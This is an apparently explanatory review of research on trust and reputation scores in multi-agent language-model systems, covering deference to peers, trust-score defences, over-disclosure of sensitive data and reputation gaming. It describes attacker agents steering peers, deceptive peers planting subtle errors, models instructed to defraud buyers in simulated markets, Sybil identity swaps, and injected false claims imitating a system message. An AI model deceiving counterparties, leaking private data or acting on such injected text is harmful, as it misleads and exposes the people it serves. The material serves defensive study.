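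The researchers also tried to train this susceptibility away. Training on example answers made the models correct more mistakes but also abandon more right answers. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and receives a reward for the right ones, worked better. Even so, the most accurate training set-up scored lower with peers (60.7%) than without them (65.6%). A later version of the paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, finds that larger models resist social influence better and also benefit from prompts designed to reduce it.

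### Learning reliability from a record

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) first tested whether small models, without help, use a record of peers' past answers to work out who tends to be right. They gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B two peers, one always right and one always wrong. Each model saw five earlier questions with both peers' responses, then the peers' responses to a new question. The researchers trained the models by rewarding right answers.

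They then swapped the peers' roles on the new question, so that the reliable peer was wrong and the unreliable one was right. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. When Qwen could see the peers' reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on a set of mathematics problems and rose slightly on programming problems. The models had evidently learned to judge the current answers and mostly ignore the record.

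But they still depended heavily on their peers. When both peers were wrong, Qwen's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 48.7% if it could see their reasoning and to 5.4% if it saw only their answers.

To address this, Zhou and colleagues split the task in two. The model first reads only the record and writes a profile of each peer's reliability. It then receives these profiles, the new question and the peers' current responses, but not the record. Because the model writes the profiles before it sees the new question, a persuasive new answer can't influence its judgment of who is reliable. In the version shown below, it also has to name the most reliable peer, and training rewards the small models for naming the right one.

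When peers gave only their answers, using the same reward without splitting the task lowered Qwen's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 73.0% to 62.2%. The model had learned to use the current answers, rather than the record, to guess which peer was reliable.

In the main experiment, each model had four peers and again saw five earlier questions. The honest group was Gemini 3 Flash and three much weaker models. In the deceptive group, one peer was always right and the other three put small errors in their reasoning to reach a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the peers explained their answers.

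| Model | Alone | Honest peers, no record | Honest peers, profiles | Deceptive peers, no record | Deceptive peers, profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (trained) | 70.0% | 78.9% | 84.4% | 78.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (trained) | 71.1% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 71.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.6% | 82.2% | 86.7% | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 84.4% | 90.0% |
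| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 83.3% | 85.6% | 87.8% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 87.8% | 98.9% |

Profiles helped every model when most of its peers were deceptive. When the peers were honest, the gains were smaller, and some models gained nothing. The test had only 90 questions, so a difference of one or two percentage points is only one or two answers. The deceptive group was also unusually favourable to deference, because one peer was always right and a model could get a perfect score by finding that peer and copying its answers.

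The profiles could also lower accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers' roles in this experiment, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. The model was now using the record, so it accepted wrong answers from the peer that had been reliable before.

The profiles are verdicts in prose, much like those in RepuNet, except that each agent writes its own from raw evidence. The experiment doesn't show whether a number would work as well. A number would be shorter, but it couldn't record that a peer is good at algebra and bad at geometry.

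### How one persistent agent moves a group

In the cases described so far, one agent reads its peers' answers and then decides. In a longer discussion, agents keep revising their beliefs, and an agent that trusts one peer can pass that peer's view on to others. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) describes this process with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen developed in 1990 to explain how people influence one another.

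In each round, an agent updates its belief as follows:

new belief = γ × starting belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × Σ *w*(*j*) × belief of agent *j*]

Here a belief is the probability that an agent gives to an answer. γ (between 0 and 1) sets how strongly the agent holds on to its belief from before the discussion, and α sets how slowly it moves away from its current belief. The weight *w*(*j*) is the agent's trust in agent *j*, and the weights add up to 1.

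Suppose six agents discuss whether the bridge is closed. One insists throughout that it is, and the other five start out certain that it is open. When the discussion settles, each of the five has a belief equal to

(1 − ψ) × starting belief + ψ × weighted average of the group,

where ψ combines γ and α into a single measure of how easily peers influence an agent. If ψ is 0.8 and all six agents have equal weights, the five end up thinking there is a 40% chance that the bridge is closed. If the persistent agent has half of all the trust, they end up at 67%, and if it has only 5%, they end up at 17%. Trust weights therefore make a big difference to how far one agent can move the group.

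However, reducing trust in the persistent agent works only if the others hold on to some of their initial belief. If they keep none of it (γ = 0), they all eventually become certain that the bridge is closed, because the persistent agent never changes its belief and the others keep averaging theirs with it and with one another. Giving the persistent agent very little weight only delays this.

Trust weights also make no difference if an agent has only one source. In a star network, all the other agents can talk only to a central agent. If the central agent is the persistent one, the others all give it a weight of 1 because it is their only peer. Lowering its score doesn't change this unless they also learn to rely more on themselves.

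Abedini and colleagues tested the model with groups of agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 or Ministral-3-14B. The agents answered 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about choosing software tools. Over ten rounds, they exchanged messages and reported how likely they thought each option was. The agents did not know the equation, which the researchers fitted to the reported beliefs afterwards. It explained 85% to 98% of the variation in those beliefs, depending on the language model and the task.

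When fitted only to the first part of a discussion, the equation explained 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10. However, beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, so predicting no further change might also do well on this test.

The effect of the agents' positions is stronger evidence for the model. The researchers added an attacker told to defend a wrong answer and counted how many agents with the right answer it converted. They used only questions that all the ordinary agents got right without the attacker. In groups of six, the attacker converted 65% of these agents from the centre of a star network, 33% when all agents could talk to each other, and 24% from the edge of a star, which is the order the model predicts.

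### Trust scores as a defence

Abedini and colleagues then used trust scores to limit the attacker's influence. Before the main test, each agent answered ten warm-up questions whose answers the system's owner knew. Its trust score was the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got 80% right scored 0.64. The other agents saw the score beside its messages, for example "TRUST_WEIGHT=0.650". No agent could see its own score.

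The prompt also told agents to make these scores the main factor in their decisions, by ranking their peers and adding up the scores behind each option. The agents therefore deferred partly because they were told to. But the instruction was the same whether the attacker's score was low or high, so comparing the two cases can show the effect of the score itself.

The table shows what share of the agents with the right answer the attacker converted, averaged over the three arrangements and both sets of questions. The attacker got a high score if it answered the warm-up questions correctly and a low score if it gave wrong answers in the warm-up too.

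| Model | No scores | Attacker has a low score | Attacker has a high score | High score, later updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Accurate scores helped protect every model from being misled, but inaccurate scores made every model much easier to mislead than having no scores. GPT-OSS-120B was the hardest model to mislead without scores and the easiest when the attacker had a high score. This is some of the clearest evidence that seeing a trust score can change what agents believe, at least when they are instructed to act on it.

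GPT-OSS-120B also seems to have deferred to the attacker more than its instructions required. When every agent can talk to every other, each ordinary agent hears from four honest peers. If each peer scores 0.64, their scores total 2.56, against at most 1 for the attacker, so the honest answer should easily win a count weighted by score. But an average of 95% over three arrangements means the attacker converted well over 80% of agents in each, assuming the average counts them equally. Unless the honest agents did very badly in the warm-up, the model was apparently following whoever had the highest score.

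To catch an attacker that behaves well only during the warm-up, the owner can keep testing. In the last column, the owner updated the scores after a random 20% of the main questions. This undid most of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than they had without scores. The owner also needs questions with known answers that agents can't distinguish from ordinary ones. These will be hard to find for work such as planning deliveries.

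Another version skipped the warm-up so that the attacker could not exploit it. This version gave every agent a score of 0.5 and relied on the random updates alone. Against an attacker that was always wrong, it helped four of the models, but the attacker's success rate with MiniMax-M2.5 rose from 10% to 16%.

### Better scores or hidden identities

Designers can respond to misplaced deference by making scores more accurate or by hiding which agent gave which answer. A more accurate score would cover one kind of task, show how many answers it is based on, and change when the agent's performance does. An honest agent could help by asking others to trust it less on unfamiliar questions. The prompt should also explain correctly what the score means. Abedini and colleagues square accuracy, which widens the gap between good and bad agents. An agent that is right 80% of the time then scores 0.64,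 and a reader who mistakes that score for its accuracy will give the agent less than half the weight it deserves in a two-option vote.

A designer can also score individual messages, so that agents don't accept a bad argument just because its sender has a good reputation. Abedini and colleagues cite a method that estimates a message's credibility from a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the text influences the output. Another method, G-Safeguard, looks for unusual patterns in the messages between agents and isolates agents that seem compromised. These methods may catch a trusted agent that starts to lie, but they can also cut off an honest agent that has good reasons for an unusual view.

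In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons without names. Agents can do the same if the system removes names and scores from their messages. This may also prevent bias from labels unrelated to accuracy. For instance, *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng) studies whether the personas that designers give to agents affect how others receive their opinions.

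The drawback is that agents can no longer tell who is usually right. In the bridge example, the log-odds rule always picks the florist's agent's answer, because that agent's vote outweighs the other three combined. Without names or scores, the bakery's agent could only follow the majority and guess if there is a tie. The table shows how often each method would give the right answer if the other three agents are right 60% of the time.

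| How often the top-rated agent is really right | Using the scores | Following the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 76% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% |
| Never, because it is lying | 0% | 43% |

If the top-rated agent either deserves its score or is only as good as the rest, using the scores is better than following the majority unless the score is wrong more than three quarters of the time. If the agent may instead be lying, following the majority is better once it lies more than a quarter of the time. Hiding identities therefore makes most sense when attackers can easily get good scores, or when acting on a bad answer does far more harm than missing a good one. Acting on a bad answer may be especially harmful when the request is for sensitive data, since an agent can't take back what it has disclosed.

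These figures assume that the bakery's agent ignores the reasons behind the answers. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, seeing the reasons raised Qwen's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 5.4% to 48.7% when both peers were wrong. But in Ko and colleagues' experiments, long arguments and capable liars misled the deciding agents even though these agents saw no names or scores. Removing names also won't help much if agents describe themselves as experts in their messages, or if a model prefers arguments written in its own style.

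A system could combine the two approaches. The agents would first answer alone, then exchange reasons without names or scores, and then answer again. A program with access to their accuracy records would combine the final answers using log-odds weights. A high score could influence the outcome without influencing the discussion, and the program would do the arithmetic that a model might get wrong. The program could also cap each agent's weight. If it treated every accuracy above 0.8 as 0.8, four dissenters rated 0.6, rather than six, could overrule the florist's agent.

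## Disclosure of sensitive information to trusted agents

Trust can also affect what information an agent discloses. Suppose the florist's agent B asks the bakery's agent A for customer data. The minimum necessary information is the least that B needs for its task, which includes the addresses but not the gate codes, since the driver could ring the bell.

A trust score estimates how B will behave, not what B needs. Suppose that sharing an item has a benefit *b*, that misuse would do harm *h*, and that B will handle the item properly with probability *p*. Sharing is worthwhile only if

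*b* > (1 − *p*) × *h*.

If sharing the addresses is worth 10 points and misuse would subtract 50, A should share them when *p* is above 0.8. A score of 0.82 would be just enough, assuming it measures this probability. Sharing gate codes that nobody needs has no benefit, so A should keep them secret even if B's score is 0.99.

### The Trust Paradox experiment

Xu and colleagues tested whether agents disclose more than necessary to agents they trust. In their experiment, a custodian agent holds sensitive information and a seeker agent asks for help. The 19 scenarios take place in companies, on a deep-sea expedition and in a colony on Mars. In one, a submarine hits a strong current, and the seeker asks for the secret code to the navigation program. The researchers set the custodian's trust in the seeker to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and collected 1,488 conversations. They used Llama-3-8B, a small model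 from 2024, and versions of GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen that the paper doesn't specify.

Their main measure is the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations in which the final output contains anything beyond the minimum necessary information. They also calculate "authorization drift", which is the variance of this rate across the three trust levels. For Llama-3-8B, the rates are 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71, with an average of 0.327. The drift is the average squared distance from that figure:

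(0.277² + 0.107² + 0.383²) / 3 = 0.078.

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.027 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.031 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.078 |

Every model disclosed too much information more often at higher trust levels. Xu and colleagues call this the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox because they believe the same trust also helps agents work together.

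These results come from AgentScope, an orchestration framework (software that passes messages between agents and sets the order of their turns). The researchers also ran DeepSeek in two other frameworks. The last column of the next table gives the drift, recalculated from the three rates.

| Framework | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 | Reported drift | Recalculated drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
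| AgentScope | 0.120 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| AutoGen | 0.379 | 0.550 | 0.557 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| LangGraph | 0.261 | 0.462 | 0.468 | 0.030 | 0.009 |

AutoGen had the lowest drift but the highest disclosure rate at every trust level. Low drift does not indicate safety, since an agent that disclosed everything to everyone would have zero drift.

The LangGraph figures are inconsistent. Even if Xu and colleagues gave the trust levels unequal weights, these three rates could not produce a drift above 0.011. A rate of about 0.68 at high trust would fit the reported drift, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. This makes it unclear whether DeepSeek was more sensitive to trust when run in LangGraph than in AgentScope.

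### What else changed with trust

The trust level also affected the custodian's strictness and level of detail through two functions that Xu and colleagues built into the system. Higher trust thus loosens the rules by design, and exposure could rise even if the model ignored the trust level. The paper has no formula for either function, and the researchers leave logging the functions' values to future work, so readers can't separate their effect from the model's own response to trust.

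The functions also make the frameworks harder to compare. Xu and colleagues used the same role prompts in all three, but connected the disclosure rules to each one differently. LangGraph, for example, had an additional verification step. Some of the differences between the frameworks may therefore come from how the rules were implemented.

The models may never have seen a numerical trust score. In the custodian prompts printed in the paper, trust is stated in words, such as "You trust Jay very much", often with reasons. In a scenario about scarce medical supplies, Jay has abused supplies before in the low-trust prompt and is described as very responsible in the high-trust one. A custodian that refuses the first Jay and helps the second is responding sensibly to evidence. The paper gives no wording for a trust level of 0.5, so those prompts probably left trust out. In terms of the four-arm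 experiment proposed earlier, the custodian saw something like a short history with a verdict, and no condition in the paper showed it only a number.

The differences between low and high trust are too large to be chance, but some of the smaller steps between levels could be. The 1,488 conversations cover six combinations of model and framework at three trust levels, so each rate in the two tables is based on about 83 conversations on average. At that sample size, the increase in DeepSeek's rate from 0.42 to 0.50 is about one standard error. Within a single scenario, each rate is based on about four conversations on average.

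### What the over-exposure rate counts

The over-exposure rate depends on what counts as necessary. In Xu and colleagues' payroll example, the total is necessary but individual salaries are not. They also describe a strict baseline that treats nothing sensitive as necessary, so any sensitive item in the output counts as over-exposure. They call the resulting rate a conservative upper bound.

This baseline is hard to defend in some of the scenarios. In one, a warehouse full of gold is on fire, and the manager can't move the gold alone. An employee offers to help and asks for the door code. GPT never over-exposed information here at low trust and always did at the two higher levels. Giving the code to a trusted employee is arguably the right decision, since the company would otherwise go bankrupt. In another, the custodian's instructions are to teach a new researcher how to identify rare plants,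 which requires sharing information.

In other scenarios, the seeker does not need to learn a secret. The commander of the Mars colony has to decide whether to open a medical store, or whether to believe a false report about a faulty filter. Mistakes here could be serious, but they concern permission or belief rather than disclosure. The filter decision is closer to deferring to a peer's answer.

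The seekers also differ in motive. Several pretend to have orders from a superior or secretly want a password for themselves, so they don't deserve a high trust level, but the employee in the fire scenario seems honest. An average over all 19 scenarios therefore mixes justified trust with misplaced trust. Xu and colleagues do report that exposure was higher for emergencies and requests outside an agent's normal duties (0.41) than for impersonation (0.20), perhaps because impersonation is easier to recognise.

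The measure can also miss leaks, because it covers only the final output. A custodian that revealed a code early in the conversation and ended with a harmless summary would pass. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) suggests that checking only the final output can miss many leaks. In its tests of five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sensitive data reached the final output of multi-agent systems in 27.2% of cases. Counting leaks in the agents' messages to one another and in their shared memory raised the total to 68.9%.

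### Whether trust made the agents more useful

The paradox requires trust to have a benefit as well as a harm. Xu and colleagues write that Llama-3-8B's task success was about 0.22 with no trust, 0.05 with low trust and 0.71 with high trust. But the same three numbers are the model's over-exposure rates, with 0.22 as the rate at a trust level of 0.5 rather than at no trust, and the chart cited for task success plots over-exposure. The paper doesn't define a measure of task success, so it provides no evidence of a separate benefit, or for its claim that the defences described below leave task success largely intact.

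In some scenarios, the two could not differ much anyway. If the seeker wants a password and the custodian discloses it, that counts as both a success for the seeker and a failure by the custodian.

In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) measured usefulness and leakage separately, though without trust scores. They paired agents that each held roughly 147 facts about a fictional person. One agent had a task, such as writing to a landlord, and GPT-5 had labelled which facts were appropriate to share for that task. Completeness is the proportion of necessary facts that the agent disclosed, and leakage is the same proportion for inappropriate facts. Over six turns, Llama 3.1 8B had a completeness of 0.245 and a leakage of 0.008, compared with 0.405 and 0.040 for the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B. None of the seven models combined high completeness with low leakage.

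These results make a trade-off between completeness and leakage plausible, but they compare different models. To show that trust causes the trade-off, an experimenter would have to vary the trust level for the same model and measure both. If higher trust increased completeness but not leakage, there would be no paradox.

### Evidence from newer models

No replication of the Trust Paradox experiment with 2026 models appears to exist, but newer models still disclose too much. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a set of 200 collaborative tasks, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%, despite explicit instructions not to. In an example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), a recruiter asks GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, to send an update about a candidate, and the agent also sends the hiring manager a sensitive background-check record. Neither study varies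 the level of trust, so the problem may be just as bad when agents have no reason to trust one another.

A cleaner experiment shows that one sentence about a recipient can change what a model discloses. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, gave models the same private data and privacy policy but described the recipient as either a human user or an AI agent. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, all from 2024. In plain text, the models leaked personal data in 83.3% of responses to a human and 94.8% of responses to an agent. In JSON, a structured data format, the difference almost disappeared (82.6% and 83.1%). These rates are high partly because the researchers designed the requests to extract data.

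It is less clear why the effect occurs. In a follow-up, GPT-4o disclosed an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an AI agent. The difference between the last two is not statistically significant, so the model may have disclosed more to any technical recipient. A similar follow-up with Llama 3.3 70B found no significant effect. A trust score such as "trust 0.82" could plausibly affect disclosure too, but how much may depend on the model and even on the output format.

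A replication could borrow its design from *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026). In that experiment, an inventor's agent answers questions from an investor's agent, and the researchers vary the evidence that the inventor's agent sees about the security of its computing environment. Another model then rates how much of the invention the inventor's agent disclosed, from 0 to 1. Replacing the security evidence with a randomly assigned trust score for the investor's agent would directly test the score's effect on disclosure. The graded scale would also distinguish revealing one detail from revealing everything, which the over-exposure rate can't do.

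### Splitting information and supervising agents

Xu and colleagues tested two defences with DeepSeek and Llama-3-8B. The first splits sensitive information among *n* custodians, so that a seeker needs at least *k* of them to cooperate. For *k* = 2, one way is to draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and give each custodian a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is compatible with every possible secret. The second defence adds a supervising agent that checks requests and can reduce or block the custodian's answer.

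| Model and defence | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no defence | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek, split information | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek, supervising agent | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, split information | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B, supervising agent | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Both defences greatly reduced Llama-3-8B's exposure at high trust, but splitting the information tripled it at low trust. Xu and colleagues attribute this increase to the extra messages between custodians, which they count as slight exposure even though the messages contain no personal information. If they are right, the exposure rate includes events that aren't leaks, so splitting works better than the rate indicates.

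If the increase is real, whether splitting helps depends on how often agents trust one another. If all requests come from agents with trust levels of 0.1 or 0.9, splitting reduces Llama-3-8B's total exposure only if more than 23% of requests come from the highly trusted agents. For DeepSeek, the threshold is 45%. Drift falls when exposure at low trust rises, so a lower drift can obscure this problem. With split information, Llama-3-8B's drift was 0.009, but it would have been twice as high if exposure at low trust had stayed at 0.05.

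Splitting a secret also works best if the custodians decide independently. If two custodians each independently give up their part 71% of the time, a seeker that needs both parts gets the secret about 50% of the time. If the custodians run on the same model and react to the same trust level in the same way, the seeker could still succeed 71% of the time. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, found that dividing up information moved privacy violations to other parts of the system instead of eliminating them.

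The supervising agent looks slightly better overall, but it is unclear why it worked. Its prompt is a general anti-fraud code that advises suspicion of urgent requests and requires at least two independent checks before sensitive operations, but doesn't tell the agent to work out what a task requires. A similar warning in the custodian's own prompt might have worked as well. The experiment also doesn't measure task success, so a supervisor that blocked every request would have scored perfectly.

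Such caution can hinder cooperation. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *PAC-BENCH* that privacy constraints substantially reduce how well agents work together. Some agents described their information too vaguely to be useful, and others made things up.

### Permissions based on scores or on tasks

A more basic choice is whether a trust score should ever loosen an agent's permissions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in language-model agents, argues for tying permissions to trust. Agents behave unpredictably, so permissions fixed in advance may be dangerous by the time an agent uses them. The survey proposes allowing an action only if its risk is below the current level of trust. The risk is the highest of three ratings, for how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far its effects reach.

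This rule would stop a newly compromised agent if its trust level fell soon enough, but it doesn't require the agent to need the information. If the gate codes had a risk rating of 0.7, B's score of 0.82 would give it access even if the driver could ring the bell.

In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) treat the Trust Paradox as established and try to solve it with a better score. They rate each agent on five layers of trust, including how reliable its statements are and how cooperatively it behaves. The combined score stays close to the weakest layer's score, so an agent can't make up for false statements by being agreeable. In their main setting, which weights the layers equally, it can be at most 1.31 times the weakest layer's score. The system recalculates the score at every step and withdraws any permission whose threshold the agent no longer meets.

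Failures also count more than successes. If an agent passes a share ρ of its checks and each failure counts three times as much as a success, its rating settles at

ρ / (ρ + 3(1 − ρ)).

An agent that passes 90% of its checks gets a score of 0.75, and one that passes 30% gets about 0.13. In a simulation where an agent stayed cooperative but its statements suddenly became unreliable, the system withdrew the agent's riskiest permission after an average of 3.1 steps. But the simulation included no language models, and it assumes that the system has informative checks for every layer. The proposal also doesn't address whether an agent needs a permission, because an agent that does well on every layer receives every permission whose threshold it meets. Withdrawing permission doesn't protect data that the agent has already copied.

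*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines the two approaches in a way that avoids this problem. It fixes permissions by action, resource and purpose, and adds a trust score as one more condition. In its banking example, an agent can get permission to make one payment within 30 seconds only if it already has permission to check the balance, states an approved purpose and has a trust score of at least 0.8. The recipient must also not come solely from an untrusted source, such as a document the agent has read. A high score can't make up for failing any other condition.

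Each agent starts with a score of 0.8. A normal action moves the score 1% of the way towards 1, and a suspicious one reduces it by 30%. One suspicious action lowers a new agent's score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal actions before it can make payments again. After three suspicious actions in a row, the score is 0.27, and the system removes all the agent's permissions and isolates it. These settings are somewhat arbitrary. In tests with other values, the system isolated an agent after 1 to 10 suspicious actions.

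Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on either of two standard benchmarks. This result reflects the whole system, so the trust score may have contributed little. It also doesn't show what happens when a trusted agent asks for data it doesn't need, but the design lets an operator refuse such a request without first deciding whether the agent is trustworthy.

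Fixing permissions by task requires someone to decide in advance what each task needs, which is easy for routine work like totaling payroll but hard for emergencies like a warehouse fire. A system could handle unexpected requests by asking a person or by granting narrower access than the agent requested. For example, if a customer's doorbell is broken, the bakery's agent could ask the bakery's owner for approval, or give the driver a gate code that works only on Thursday morning.

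## How agents manage and game their own scores

An agent that gains customers, access or influence from a high trust score has a reason to raise it, and doing better work is often the hardest way. The computer scientists Reid Kerr and Robin Cohen described several easier ways in 2009, and researchers now test whether language models use them.

| Route | What the agent does | What the score leaves out |
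|---|---|---|
| Small deals first | Earns good ratings on cheap deals, then cheats on an expensive one | How much was at stake |
| Early cheating | Cheats before anyone can see its ratings | The latest evidence |
| End defection | Cheats when it has little future business to lose | Whether the agent still needs its score |
| New identity | Drops a bad record and returns as a newcomer | Who is behind the name |
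| Traded praise | Swaps good ratings with accomplices | Whether the raters are independent |
| Slander | Gives its rivals bad ratings | Whether the rater has a motive |

### Spending a good record

Suppose the florist's agent earns nine good ratings by carrying bread for the bakery in the florist's van, on nine jobs worth $20 each. The beta formula gives it a score of 0.91. The bakery then trusts it with $2,000 of wedding cakes, which the agent sells to someone else. The bakery gives it a bad rating, but its score falls only to 0.83, even though 8% of the goods, by value, reached the right customers.

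In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) came close to testing how much damage an agent can do with an established record. They ran three markets in which 100 agents bought, sold and rated one another for 30 simulated days. They then copied each market, put one of five models in charge of 20 agents, and told it to make money from the others, for instance by listing goods it didn't own. The 20 agents kept their trading histories, most of which a different model had built up.

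Over the next week, 33.4% of these agents' agreed sales went through with an item missing or worse than described, compared with 15.4% under ordinary instructions. GPT-5.4's rate rose the most, from 13.9% to 55.5%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent.

However, buyers could do little to protect themselves, because the inspection tool returned the quality value stored with the seller's listing. Wang and colleagues recalculated the earnings, assuming that buyers who inspected an item would notice a problem and refuse to buy. Under that assumption, cheating raised earnings only from $17.65 to $18.18. A good record may therefore be worth much less to a cheat if buyers can check the goods. The comparison doesn't show how much the ratings themselves influenced buyers.

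### Cheating before the ratings appear

In the market of Lei and colleagues, ratings appear only after a delay, so sellers can profit from cheating in the meantime. A high-quality product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, while a low-quality one costs $2 and sells for $3. Sellers can label either kind as high-quality or low-quality, and the label sets the price. With a budget of $18 per round, a seller can make four high-quality products and earn $16 honestly, or make nine low-quality ones, label them as high-quality and earn $54. A cheating seller can therefore earn up to $38 more than an honest one in each round before the bad ratings appear.

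### Defecting near the end

Suppose an agent gains 3 points once by cheating, then loses 1 point in every later round because of the bad rating. If *m* rounds remain after it cheats, its net gain is 3 − *m*, so it gains overall when fewer than three rounds remain. In a ten-round market, that means cheating in round 8, 9 or 10. If the rating takes two extra rounds to appear, the agent gains overall by cheating from round 6 onwards.

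An uncertain ending helps deter cheating. When another round follows with probability *p*, an agent can expect *p*/(1 − *p*) later rounds on average, so cheating is profitable only if *p* is below 0.75. With a known ending, buyers who anticipate cheating will stop relying on scores in the last three rounds, which makes cheating attractive even earlier, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Human sellers seem to behave somewhat like this. In a 2010 study of eBay, the economists Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found that sellers' negative feedback rose above its earlier average just before they left the site. Lei and colleagues cite an increase of 44%. Some of these sellers may have planned to leave and stopped caring about their ratings. Others may have run into trouble, shipped orders late and quit because buyers were staying away. Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers with worse reputations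 were more likely to leave, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

An agent may know more precisely than an eBay seller when its trading will end. In Lei and colleagues' market, for example, each seller's prompt includes the current round and the total number of rounds.

### Returning under a new identity

An agent gains by replacing its identity if newcomers have a higher score than it does and the increase is worth more than a new account costs. The beta formula gives newcomers a score of 0.5, so any agent with a lower score has an incentive to start over.

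*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested this in a simulated used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers. One dishonest operator controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones, using several writing styles so that the listings looked unrelated. Security researchers call this use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Buyers couldn't see sellers' names, but they saw each seller's score, which was the share of upvotes among its last ten votes. Whenever a false seller's score fell below 0.3, the program replaced that seller with a new one whose score started at 0.8. Gemini 3 Flash played the sellers, and Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 played the buyers.

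A buyer who paid $30,000 for a poor car described as good lost $25,000, because the car was worth only $5,000. But buyers were fairly careful. The operator took less than 5% of the market's revenue with three false sellers, and only 10% to 17% with nine, even though it then controlled three quarters of the sellers. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores, while the false sellers' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. The fraud still hurt honest sellers, because buyers became more reluctant to buy from anyone. They made about ten bids per round with three false sellers and only six with nine.

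The program, rather than a model, controlled when false sellers changed identity. It replaced a seller only when its score fell below 0.3, even though a newcomer started at 0.8. Replacing each false seller after its first few bad votes would probably have made the fraud much harder to spot.

The buyers also didn't make full use of the scores. When Karten and colleagues told Gemini buyers to compare each car's price and description with the seller's score, the operator's share of revenue fell by roughly 30% in the market with six false sellers. The researchers also ran the market with hidden scores, which could have shown what effect the scores had, but they report sales results only from the runs with visible scores.

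### Praise, slander and forged credentials

An agent with 8 good ratings and 2 bad ones has a beta score of 0.75. Ten good ratings from an accomplice raise it to 0.86, while ten bad ratings from a rival lower it to 0.41. False bad ratings move a good score further than the same number of false good ratings because the score is already closer to 1 than to 0.

Slandering a rival often benefits a seller less than arranging false praise for itself. The seller keeps the benefit of false praise, but if it ruins the reputation of one of its twenty rivals, most of that rival's customers go to the other nineteen. Slander is therefore most tempting when there are only two or three competitors. Both methods need ratings that are cheap to submit, such as those Xiong and colleagues found on the ERC-8004 registry. There is little evidence on whether language models trade praise on their own initiative.

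There is better evidence on how models respond to false claims. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which assistant agents choose restaurants or building contractors for customers. The researchers added false claims to some businesses' descriptions. One restaurant claimed a Michelin listing and a James Beard award nomination, another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and the top rating in the city, and a third warned that health inspectors had found contamination at nearby restaurants. In the most aggressive description, a restaurant imitated an emergency system message to claim that a named competitor had closed because of an *E. coli* outbreak and that the FBI was investigating others for credit card fraud.

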